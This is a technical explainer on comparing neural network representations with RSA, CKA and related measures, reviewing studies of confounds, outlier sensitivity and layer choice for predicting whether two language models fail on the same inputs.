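Suppose two language models solve arithmetic word problems, and the recorded layer in each has a single neuron. In the "length model", the neuron tracks how long a problem is, and the model fails on long problems. In the "steps model", the neuron tracks how many calculations a problem needs, and the model fails when there are many. For one-dimensional representations, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Longer problems in a textbook usually need more calculations, so the correlation there might be 0.975, which gives a CKA of 0.95. The models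 would also fail on nearly the same problems. But if a set has equal numbers of short and long problems, and half of each need few calculations while half need many, the correlation and the CKA are both 0, and on half of the problems exactly one model fails. The textbook score therefore supports a prediction about more problems from the same textbook, but not about problems in which length and number of calculations are uncorrelated.

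### The mimic effect

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mimic effect, in which two systems that rely on different features have similar geometries because the features vary together across the stimuli. The distances between categories must match for both features, because RSA compares those distances and not just whether each feature predicts an object's category. For example, if one system represents only how shiny objects are and another only their shape, RSA between them could be high because balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both.

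In their first study, Dujmović and colleagues compared points in a plane using two rules. One rule gives a high similarity to points close together, the other to points in the same direction from the origin. They drew 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1) to represent two categories of object. The two centers are 9.9 apart and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, so both rules separate the categories and the two similarity matrices correlate strongly. They then drew points around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centers are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so only the distance rule separates them and the correlation is low. They call this dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

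The second study produced both effects in image classifiers. The researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured the distances between the ten classes in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single pixel to every image, in a location that depended on the image's class, and trained further networks on these marked images. In one condition, they chose the ten locations so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the class distances in the ordinary network. In two others, the correlation was near zero or negative. The networks trained on marked images relied entirely on the pixel, classifying marked images perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance. The pixel did not affect the ordinary network's accuracy.

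When the pixel locations mirrored the ordinary network's geometry, RSA on marked images was about as high between the ordinary network and a pixel network as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower with the other placements. All the pixel networks classified the marked images perfectly, so the large differences in RSA did not correspond to differences in accuracy on those images. The high RSA also gave no indication that the pixel network would fail once the pixel was removed. RSA on unmarked images would have indicated this, since it was low for every pixel network. These scores come from only 50 images, the five in each class whose activity was most typical of the class. This selection favors differences between classes over differences within them.

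The third study replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, of two macaques. The stimuli were 3,200 images in eight categories, and a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels was added to indicate the category. The researchers trained the patch networks from scratch so that features from earlier ImageNet training could not explain a match. When the patch locations mirrored the monkeys' representational geometry, a network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images. Without the patches, its score was low. Ranking the two networks by RSA would therefore produce a tie on the images with patches and a clear win for the ImageNet network on the images without them. The tie is somewhat artificial, because the monkeys had viewed only the original images.

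All of these results required the researchers to know the target geometry and deliberately copy it, which doesn't happen with natural confounds. The fourth study removed that requirement. Using 92 test images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects, the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to the hierarchy of categories, with pixels for animate things near each other and pixels for faces closer still. Averaged over five such arrangements, networks that relied on the pixel matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random placement gave a significantly lower score. In ordinary photographs, color, texture and background could all follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in many ways.

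That makes such confounds plausible, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't establish whether confounds explain any published result. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, supply some evidence from real data. The Brain-Score benchmark ranks networks partly by how well they predict activity in the same region of monkey cortex. In a controlled experiment on one of its datasets, a good proportion of the score came from the images' backgrounds rather than the objects. The score measures prediction, not RSA correlation, but the same backgrounds could affect both.

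### Replies from defenders of RSA

Defenders of RSA appear to have published no direct reply to these simulations. The closest exchange followed a broader critique by Bowers and others of neural networks as models of human vision. Golan, Taylor and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, who helped to develop RSA, replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023). They point out that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make testable predictions for any input. They also say that an ideal model would account for behavior and brain activity both in natural conditions and in designed experiments, which is close to what the critics want. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues report wide agreement that psychology should help to build better models, but continuing disagreement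 over how to evaluate the correspondence between networks and humans.

Dujmović and colleagues also consider a defense based on the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On that view, two systems with matching geometries represent the stimuli similarly by definition, whichever features they rely on. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match can still disappear on other stimuli. This answer seems sufficient for anyone trying to forecast behavior, because a forecast usually concerns other stimuli. They object to using RSA to compare two complex systems on complex stimuli, where too many hypotheses fit the same correlation, but not to using it when one of the two matrices comes from an explicit hypothesis, such as that brightness drives the responses.

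Höfling and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, suggest that the usual alignment measures may be good enough for finding models that predict neural activity, while claims about shared computation may need stronger evidence. But the pixel networks show that prediction can fail too, so even using the scores to find predictive models depends on future inputs containing the confound.

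### Removing the inputs' own similarity

Similarity between the inputs themselves is a confound in almost any dataset. Two photographs with nearly the same pixel values will produce nearly the same activity in the early layers of most networks, including ones with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced deconfounded CKA to correct for this.

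To see how large the effect can be, suppose that each network's centered inner-product matrix is the sum of two parts. One is proportional to the matrix of the raw inputs, and the other is unrelated to both that matrix and the other network's second part. If the raw-input part makes up 95% of each matrix's sum of squares, CKA is 0.95, even though the networks share only what was already in the inputs.

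The correction begins with the raw inputs. The researcher computes their similarity matrix $K^0$ in the same way as for a layer, for instance from inner products of pixel values. For each network separately, the researcher then finds the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits the network's own matrix K, and subtracts it:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

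This is linear regression with one predictor, in which every pair of inputs is a data point. Subtraction can leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which an inner-product matrix never has, so Cui and colleagues set those eigenvalues to zero and rescale the rest. They then compute CKA between the two adjusted matrices. For deconfounded RSA, they apply the same regression to distances and compute Spearman's correlation between the residuals, which makes the eigenvalue step unnecessary.

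They demonstrated the correction on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a pretrained one, using different noise for each. CKA between the random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, so the order was as expected. The random pair's score is still far from zero, so corrected scores should also be compared with a random baseline. Some of the remaining similarity may come from the small-sample bias that Murphy and colleagues described, since the test used so few images.

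In a larger test, Cui and colleagues made 50 random networks, either by adding noise to the weights or by shuffling them. These gave a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when neither network has learned anything. They then compared an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these trained pairs scored above the 95% range for random pairs. The table gives this count as a percentage for successive blocks of layers, first for noise and then for shuffling.

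| Block | CKA | Deconfounded CKA | RSA | Deconfounded RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The correction helps considerably in the first four blocks but hardly at all in the last four, which are closest to the output and often the ones of interest for predicting behavior. Cui and colleagues suspect that the deep layers of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks really do differ, because the classes differ. They also allow that input similarity may affect deep layers in ways that a linear regression can't remove.

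The correction had a correspondingly small effect on behavioral prediction. Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and used the one most accurate on corrupted images as the reference. They tested whether networks less similar to the reference also differed more from it in accuracy on those images. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with CKA and 0.145 with deconfounded CKA. The correction mattered much more when they fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences and compared each result with the original model. Similarity to the original should fall as the language gets further from English. Deconfounded CKA followed that pattern closely (rank correlation 0.92), while plain CKA tended to go the other way (−0.36).

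Regressing out raw-input similarity would not remove the mimic effect, since a single pixel barely changes the similarity between two images. It can also remove similarity that helps explain the networks' behavior. If two networks both classify images by overall brightness, for example, the similarity it subtracts is part of why they behave alike. It is therefore sensible to report the score both before and after correction.

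### From one dataset to another

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied how much the choice of dataset matters among models in actual use. They took 64 pretrained vision models and 23 image datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, satellite photographs and medical scans. On each dataset, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. For every two datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores to see whether model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

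The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the pairs is therefore fairly consistent across datasets, but scores on one dataset typically account for only a little over half of the variation in scores on another. The values are less consistent than the order. Pairs with a very high or very low average similarity kept roughly the same score on every dataset, whereas pairs in the middle varied a good deal. Results on aircraft and medical images were inconsistent with those on almost every other dataset.

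The models' training objective affected how consistent their similarities were across datasets more than their architecture or size did. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent. Similarities between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with text were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on particular categories produces features that suit those categories and transfer poorly to others, though they note that the self-supervised representations may also be further removed from the models' task behavior.

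The relation between similarity and performance also varied by dataset. On most datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. The relation was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of models were both accurate despite low similarity. This is probably because varied photographs offer many clues, including backgrounds, so models can classify them well in several ways. On specialized images, such as medical scans, the correlation was consistently low. Accuracy was measured with a linear probe trained on each model's representations, so it reflects what information can be decoded from them, not whether models make the same mistakes.

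A dataset with many categories creates a further problem, which *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) describes. CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and the categories dominate when there are many of them. Suppose half of the variance in a layer separates ten categories, spread evenly over nine directions, and the other half separates images within categories, spread evenly over 450 directions. Two models share the first half exactly and have nothing in common in the second. CKA squares the variance in each direction, so with enough images it comes to

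$$\frac{0.5^2/9}{0.5^2/9+0.5^2/450}=\frac{50}{51}\approx 0.98$$

If the researcher uses images from one category only, the shared half disappears and CKA falls to about zero.

*Dogs aren't Cars*, which won both tracks of the 2026 Re-Align Challenge on representational alignment, reports this kind of change in real vision models. With varied images, the models that aligned most closely were the ones with the lowest capacity. The paper attributes this to small models having no room for idiosyncratic representations beyond the category structure that any competent classifier needs. When the test images showed only breeds of dog, architectures disagreed in ways that the category structure had hidden. Capacity is only one possible explanation for the first result, but the second bears directly on shared failures. If two classifiers differ mainly in which breeds they confuse, a score dominated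 by the difference between dogs and cars reveals very little about how their errors differ.

### A procedure for choosing test inputs

To predict whether a second model will fail on the same prompts, the engineer should first write down which prompts the prediction covers. If it covers customers' questions over the next month, the test inputs should be a random sample of recent questions. If it covers arithmetic, general text is a poor substitute for arithmetic problems. The engineer should also compute the score within narrow groups, such as one type of problem or one level of difficulty, just as comparing dog breeds is more informative than comparing a mixture of dogs and cars. Each group has to be large enough to give a stable score. In the study by Ciernik and colleagues, linear CKA on ImageNet stabilized at about 10,000 images, or ten per class.

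A random sample preserves whatever correlations exist among the features of real prompts, so the engineer needs a second set designed to break them. For the word problems, this means writing equal numbers of short problems with many steps and long problems with few. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such controlled experiments whenever a conclusion depends on ruling out a confound. Nobody can vary every feature independently, and a designed set protects only against the confounds its author thought of. It also doesn't represent normal use, so the two sets should be scored separately. The random sample better predicts how often the models will fail together next month, while the designed set better predicts whether they will continue to do so if the prompts change.

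The most useful designed inputs are those on which rival hypotheses predict different behavior. For example, the length model should solve a short problem with many steps, but the steps model should not. A long problem with many steps doesn't distinguish the two, since both should fail. Before collecting real data, the engineer can test the chosen inputs by generating simulated answers from each hypothesis, running the planned analysis on them, and checking whether it identifies the hypothesis that produced them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) applied this check to 20 vision models fitted to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. The analysis identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with very large amounts of simulated data.

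If the engineer fits anything to the data, such as a linear probe for failures, variants of one prompt must not appear in both the fitting set and the test set. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, found this mistake in 18 of 19 papers that used the same collection of brain recordings. Each participant had viewed 72 images 72 times each, and the 18 papers put recordings of the same image in both sets. A decoder could then succeed by recognizing the image instead of its category. This inflated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42% and let decoders identify made-up categories with no meaning. Dividing the data by stimulus prevents this. For a language model, paraphrases of one question should count as one stimulus.

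Finally, the engineer should compute two baselines on the same inputs. The first is the score between untrained networks with the two models' architectures, which also captures any inflation from layer width. The second is the score between each model and the raw inputs, represented by pixel values for images and, for text, perhaps by word overlap between prompts and simple features such as length. If untrained networks score 0.93 on the engineer's prompts, a score of 0.95 between the trained models is hardly evidence of anything they have learned. If untrained networks score 0.30 and neither model resembles the raw inputs, 0.95 is much harder to dismiss, though a confound such as the telltale pixel could still produce it.

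## Choosing a similarity measure

Even with the prompts fixed, different measures can give very different scores for the same activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that widely used measures often disagree on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Each measure ignores certain changes to a representation and weights some directions of activity more than others, so the choice should depend on the behavior the engineer wants to predict.

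Three measures besides RSA and linear CKA are in common use. For the Procrustes distance, which allows a rotation or reflection, the researcher first centers both matrices and scales them to unit size. The squared distance is then 2 − 2s, where s is a match score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the researcher lists the k inputs closest to each input in both systems, and averages the fraction that the two lists share. Fitted linear prediction is the linear predictivity that Braun and colleagues used, and its score is the share of variance that the regression explains:

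$$R^2(X\to Y)=1-\min_M\frac{\|XM-Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}$$

where M is the matrix of regression weights.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | What it weights most | Behavioral question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranked distances | Rotation, uniform scaling, and anything else that keeps the order of the distances | High-variance directions, which determine most distances | Will two systems judge or confuse the same pairs of inputs? |
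| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | Directions by the square of their variance, and inputs with very large activations | Would readouts with small weights agree, on average over many tasks? |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation and uniform scaling | Directions in proportion to their variance | Could one readout serve both systems after a rotation, with a small average error? |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | Rotation, uniform scaling, and movements of whole, well-separated clusters | Whatever separates an input from those closest to it | Would two systems retrieve the same past cases for a new one? |
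| Fitted linear prediction | Any invertible linear change to the predicting system | Directions of the predicted system in proportion to their variance | Could a new linear readout of one system reproduce a linear readout of the other? |

A single prompt can make these measures give very different scores. Suppose two models' representations of 10,000 prompts are unrelated, each spread evenly over 100 directions, except that one prompt produces an activation vector 100 times the typical length in both models. Linear CKA is then 0.97. The Procrustes match score is 0.54 and linear prediction explains about half of the variance, because that prompt makes up half of each model's total variance. RSA and nearest-neighbor overlap stay near zero, because the prompt accounts for only 0.02% of the pairs and one of the 10,000 neighbor lists.

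The reverse can happen too. If two models have identical representations except that this prompt produces the huge vector in only one of them, CKA drops from 1 to 0.10 while RSA stays above 0.99.

### A few directions or a few inputs

CKA is so sensitive because of how it combines principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which a layer's activity varies. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance along component i of X, and let the unit vector $u_X^i$ list the inputs' positions along it. Then

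$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances. If one component in each system has nearly all the variance, CKA depends almost entirely on how well those two match. This is why X = (a, b) and Y = (a, c) scored 0.9999 earlier, although their nearest-neighbor overlap is only about 0.3 with ten neighbors and a thousand inputs.

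Dominant components also arise in ordinary training. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers in very wide or deep image classifiers, and found a large block of consecutive layers with almost identical representations. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the block to a small group of images. In a deep classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a few images had values on the first principal component that were orders of magnitude above the median. These images shared a background color, which was blue in one training run and white in another. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values removed the block in all three runs, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

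CKA detected a real similarity between these layers, which responded to the same few images with very large activations. But the high scores mostly reflected a background color and revealed little about the other images. Layers inside the block looked very different between training runs because each run had its own dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues were also able to eliminate the block by penalizing the dominant component during training, without hurting performance on new images.

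Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when only some of the inputs move. Take a centered representation X, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs in place, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

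for ρ up to one half. Here m is the mean of the inputs left in place, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of the original representations, and D estimates how many directions the activity effectively occupies. The direction of the shift does not appear in the formula. If the next layer's weights ignore that direction, the shift has no effect on the output, yet CKA can fall from 1 to almost 0.

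They confirmed this in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Using 10,000 training images, they moved one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to zero, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

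More local measures avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. Davari and colleagues found that moving a whole cluster did not affect a nonlinear version of CKA when they tuned it to compare only nearby points, but they warn that such a narrow setting may capture only trivial relationships. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, the same local setting needed three times as many ImageNet images as linear CKA to give stable scores, and its scores depended more on which images were sampled.

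### Changing CKA while accuracy stays the same

The shifted classes produce low scores for representations that work equally well. A score that is too high is a greater risk for the engineer, and Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can produce those too. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while reaching a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. They could make the first and last layers highly similar (85.4% accuracy), all the layers similar (85.5%), or all the layers dissimilar (85.4%). They also made the map of scores look like a Christmas tree (85.5%) and a goblin (85.3%).

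In the network with uniformly high scores, training had pushed part of a single class far from all the other images. This was not an explicit training objective, but it is the kind of shift that the theorem describes.

The risk this poses to CKA users depends on where their models come from. The manipulation took deliberate optimization, and it concerned layers within one network, not two models that behave differently. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can also give different answers on individual images. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that many applications may never involve such transformations. They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with many publicly released models. The dominant images found by Nguyen and colleagues are a reason for some caution even when the procedure is known.

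### Variance and importance

Outlying inputs are fairly easy to find and remove. Training also gives some features much more variance than others, even when the output depends on them equally, and this is harder to correct for.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists, computing each from the last hidden layer in a single linear step. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. If each feature occupies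 one direction, linear CKA gives the easy one about a hundred times as much weight.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arises because networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, a network can compute exclusive-or as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps, so they spread activity over different patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance of all the patterns relevant to it, the gap disappeared.

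Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks output both with perfect accuracy. In Transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to take up more variance.

The bias toward easy features has exceptions. In some image networks with residual connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, an object's shape accounted for the most variance, even though the networks learned shape more slowly than color. Training with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly silences neurons, produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. Researchers therefore can't correct a similarity score by assuming a fixed relation between a feature's difficulty and the variance it accounts for.

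These biases can lead similarity measures to rank networks incorrectly. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features and found that, by RSA, two networks computing hard features could be less similar to each other than either was to a network computing only easy ones. In *Representation biases*, a network that computed one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to a network that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

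The tasks were artificial, but shared failures probably involve hard or rare features more often than easy ones. The features that matter for predicting these failures may therefore have little influence on the similarity score.

Switching measures does not reliably solve this. RSA gave similar results with cosine distances, which are less directly affected by variance. A measure that ignored variance and weighted every dimension equally would mostly compare activity that has no effect on behavior, because the network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that the high scores are partly justified, since the networks do share the computation of the easy feature.

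A variance-weighted score may be better suited to predicting what a new readout will learn from a representation than what the existing readout does with it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on a network's existing representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

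### Similar geometry, different neurons

RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so they ignore how a layer's information is distributed among its neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to images of the digit 3 and another only to images of the digit 8. Rotating the representation by 45° gives one neuron that responds equally to both digits and another that responds to them with opposite signs. The three scores don't change, and rotating the weights of a linear readout to match keeps its outputs the same.

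*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa et al., 2026) proposes comparing the neurons directly. In an encoding manifold, each point is a neuron instead of a stimulus, and its position depends on the neuron's responses to the stimuli. In the retina, the points form clusters that correspond to known cell types, whereas in the mouse primary visual cortex they form a continuum. The researchers compare two encoding manifolds using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching between two sets of neurons that best preserves the distances within each set. They convert this distance into a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

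Their main experiment used small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an additional objective that pulled together neurons preferring the same digit. They then recorded the activity of the 800 neurons just before the output layer on 500 test images. The first four rows of the table give similarity to the normally trained networks.

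| | Normal training | Clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Encoding-manifold similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| Attribution entropy | 5.919 | 5.756 |
| Attribution overlap between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |

None of the first three scores differed significantly between the two groups. By these measures, a clustered network resembled a normal one about as closely as two normal ones resembled each other. The encoding manifolds and attribution patterns, however, were clearly different. Attribution patterns estimate how much each neuron contributes to each digit's output by multiplying the neuron's activity by the output's sensitivity to it. In the clustered networks, each digit depended on fewer neurons (lower entropy), and different digits had less similar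 patterns (lower overlap; p < 0.001 for both differences).

The behavioral difference is much weaker evidence. Averaged over the three strongest levels of blur, the two groups differ by 3.6 percentage points, and both misclassify more than two thirds of the images. Guessing would get 10% right. The difference is not significant at any one of these levels (p = 0.160, 0.064 and 0.695), and including the two milder levels shrinks the average gap to 2.3 points. On unblurred images, the normal networks were 98.6% accurate and the clustered ones 98.3%. That gap is statistically significant but tiny, although it means the clustered networks made about a fifth more errors.

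The CKA score of 0.976 was therefore not misleading for a prediction about clear digits. The blur results come from inputs unlike those used to compute the score, and average accuracies don't show whether the networks misclassify the same images. The additional objective also made individual neurons more selective and changed their connections, so Bertram and colleagues can't attribute the loss of accuracy to clustering alone, as they acknowledge. The experiment is more convincing as a warning against inferring shared mechanisms from a high CKA score, since networks can distribute the same task differently among their neurons with hardly any effect on CKA.

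The standard measures were somewhat sensitive to the change. When Bertram and colleagues made the clustering objective five times stronger, CKA with the normal network fell from 0.982 to 0.936 and RSA from 0.968 to 0.897. They also selected groups of about 100 neurons from brain recordings and larger models. Some groups were spread across the encoding manifold and others were concentrated in a few parts of it. Both kinds usually matched the full population about equally well by RSA and CKA. But in one network trained to predict neural activity, RSA was 0.88 for the spread-out groups and 0.75 for the concentrated ones. It is also unclear how much a difference in encoding manifolds reveals about circuits, because nobody has yet validated the Gromov–Wasserstein score against known circuit differences between systems.

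### The cost of flexible fitting

Fitted linear prediction tolerates more differences than the other measures. This is useful when two representations contain the same information but one stretches some directions more than the other, which lowers CKA. It also helps when one network has activity that the other lacks. Suppose X consists of one feature, and Y consists of that feature plus nine unrelated ones, all with equal variance. Linear CKA is 0.32, and X explains only 10% of the variance in Y, but Y predicts X perfectly.

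Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, had to account for this asymmetry when training networks to solve memory and decision tasks in new ways. Their approach was to penalize similarity to an existing solution, but a network can keep the old solution and still lower its CKA and RSA scores toward zero by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalized how well the new network's activity predicted the old network's, because adding irrelevant activity does not make that prediction worse.

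The resulting networks often stored information in oscillations instead of steady states. In one memory task, the first alternative network did better than the standard networks when noise was high and the delay long, but worse when the delay was short. Low predictability in the right direction therefore went with different behavior, though the evidence comes from only two alternative networks per task, trained in sequence.

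The disadvantage of a flexible fit is that it can make different models look equally good. Avitan and Golan measured this in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, the study of odd-one-out judgments mentioned earlier. A vision model can predict which of three photographs, a, b and c, people will choose from the similarities S between its representations of them:

$$p(a\ \text{is odd})=\frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

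The more similar b and c are, the more likely the model is to choose a. The temperature T controls how random the choices are. Before computing the similarity matrix S, the researchers multiply the representations X by a matrix W fitted to the choices, so $S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}$.

They first fitted a W for each of the 20 vision models to the human judgments, and set T so that the models' simulated answers varied as much as people's did. They then picked one model as the source and generated synthetic answers from it. They refitted all 20 models, including the source, to those answers from scratch and tested them on new images. If the procedure can identify the source, the source should best predict the synthetic answers for the new images.

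With thousands of training trials, the source model that generated the data ranked first in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% by chance. The rate was still below 50% at 100,000 trials and below 80% at 4.2 million. Reducing every model to 500 principal components, so that each W had the same number of parameters, did not improve the results. The errors were also systematic, with one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, often ranking first on data generated by other models. Source models whose geometry had changed most in the original fit to human judgments were harder to identify, which suggests that the fitting had removed some of what distinguished them.

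Less flexible fits made the source easier to identify but predicted the human judgments less accurately. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study that tried to identify networks from noiseless activations. When the correct architecture was among the candidates, CKA always ranked it first, while linear regression sometimes did not. When the correct architecture was absent, however, regression was somewhat less likely than CKA to choose the wrong family of models.

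The 80% figure depends on the task and the candidate models, and it fell to about 70% when the researchers added ten more models. Real comparisons are even harder because the true source of human judgments is not among the candidates. A fitted model that predicts choices well on new images can be used to forecast similar choices. However, its success is evidence about the model combined with W, and gives much less support to a forecast about the original model without the fit.

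### Choosing for the engineer's prediction

The engineer's second model will keep its own readout, so a measure that allows a freely fitted map is a poor first choice. RSA and CKA allow less adjustment, but they still ignore rotations, which might change the existing readout's output. The engineer can compute both and then check the lengths of the activation vectors. If CKA is high and RSA with ranked distances is low, a few prompts with very large activations may explain the difference. The engineer can test this by recomputing CKA without the 1% of prompts with the largest activations, and then without the top 10%, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with images.

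A similar check for neglected features is to remove the largest principal components from both models before comparing them, which can expose disagreements that those components hide. In one of the networks that Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied, keeping only the top two components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the largest components also increases the share of noise, so a low score on what remains justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the models will behave differently.

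If the recorded layer is the last one before a linear readout, the engineer can simply compare the models' outputs on the same prompts, because the outputs already reflect which directions each readout uses and how strongly. In earlier layers, a direction with little variance may still strongly affect the output after several nonlinear steps, and no similarity measure can detect this from the recorded activity alone.

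## Choosing layers and correcting for the search

Two language models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare. The engineer's score of 0.95 could come from the two last layers, from an average over all the pairs, or from the best pair. These scores support different predictions, and picking the best of many pairs raises the score even when the models have nothing in common.

### Four ways to choose a layer

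The simplest method is to choose the layer before computing any scores. The default is usually the last hidden layer, immediately before the readout. Every model has one, so there is no need to work out which layers correspond, and normally only one linear step separates it from the output. No later hidden layer can undo a similarity found there, although different readout weights can. This makes it the natural choice for predicting shared failures. It is less suitable when the behavior depends on something that varies more between models in earlier layers. For example, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity in early layers had the strongest association with how well two language models cooperated.

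Researchers can also match layers by relative depth, for example by comparing the middle layers of two models. This suits predictions about intermediate steps, such as whether a property that a probe finds in one model can be decoded at a similar stage in the other. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) supports the practice. A text had very similar nearest neighbors at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and again at layers 30 and 40, while some other pairs of layers shared no neighbors. The match in depth is only approximate, because the models have 32 and 42 layers, which puts layers 10 and 20 at 31% and 48% of the way up.

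An average over all pairs of layers gives one number for two whole models, which may suit predictions about broad tendencies that no single layer determines. But it also compares the first layer of one model with the last layer of the other, so a model whose representations change a lot from layer to layer will score low against everything, including an exact copy. Potter and colleagues used this average for 23 models, and phi-4 scored only 0.92 against itself. They also matched each layer with its most similar counterpart in the other model and averaged those scores. With this method, identical models score 1, and the least similar pair, two sizes of Gemma 3, rises from 0.106 to 0.288.

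The last option is to report the most similar pair of layers. This shows whether any layer of one model resembles any layer of the other, which helps in deciding where to try stitching. It is weak evidence about shared failures, because the two layers may be at very different depths, followed by different processing.

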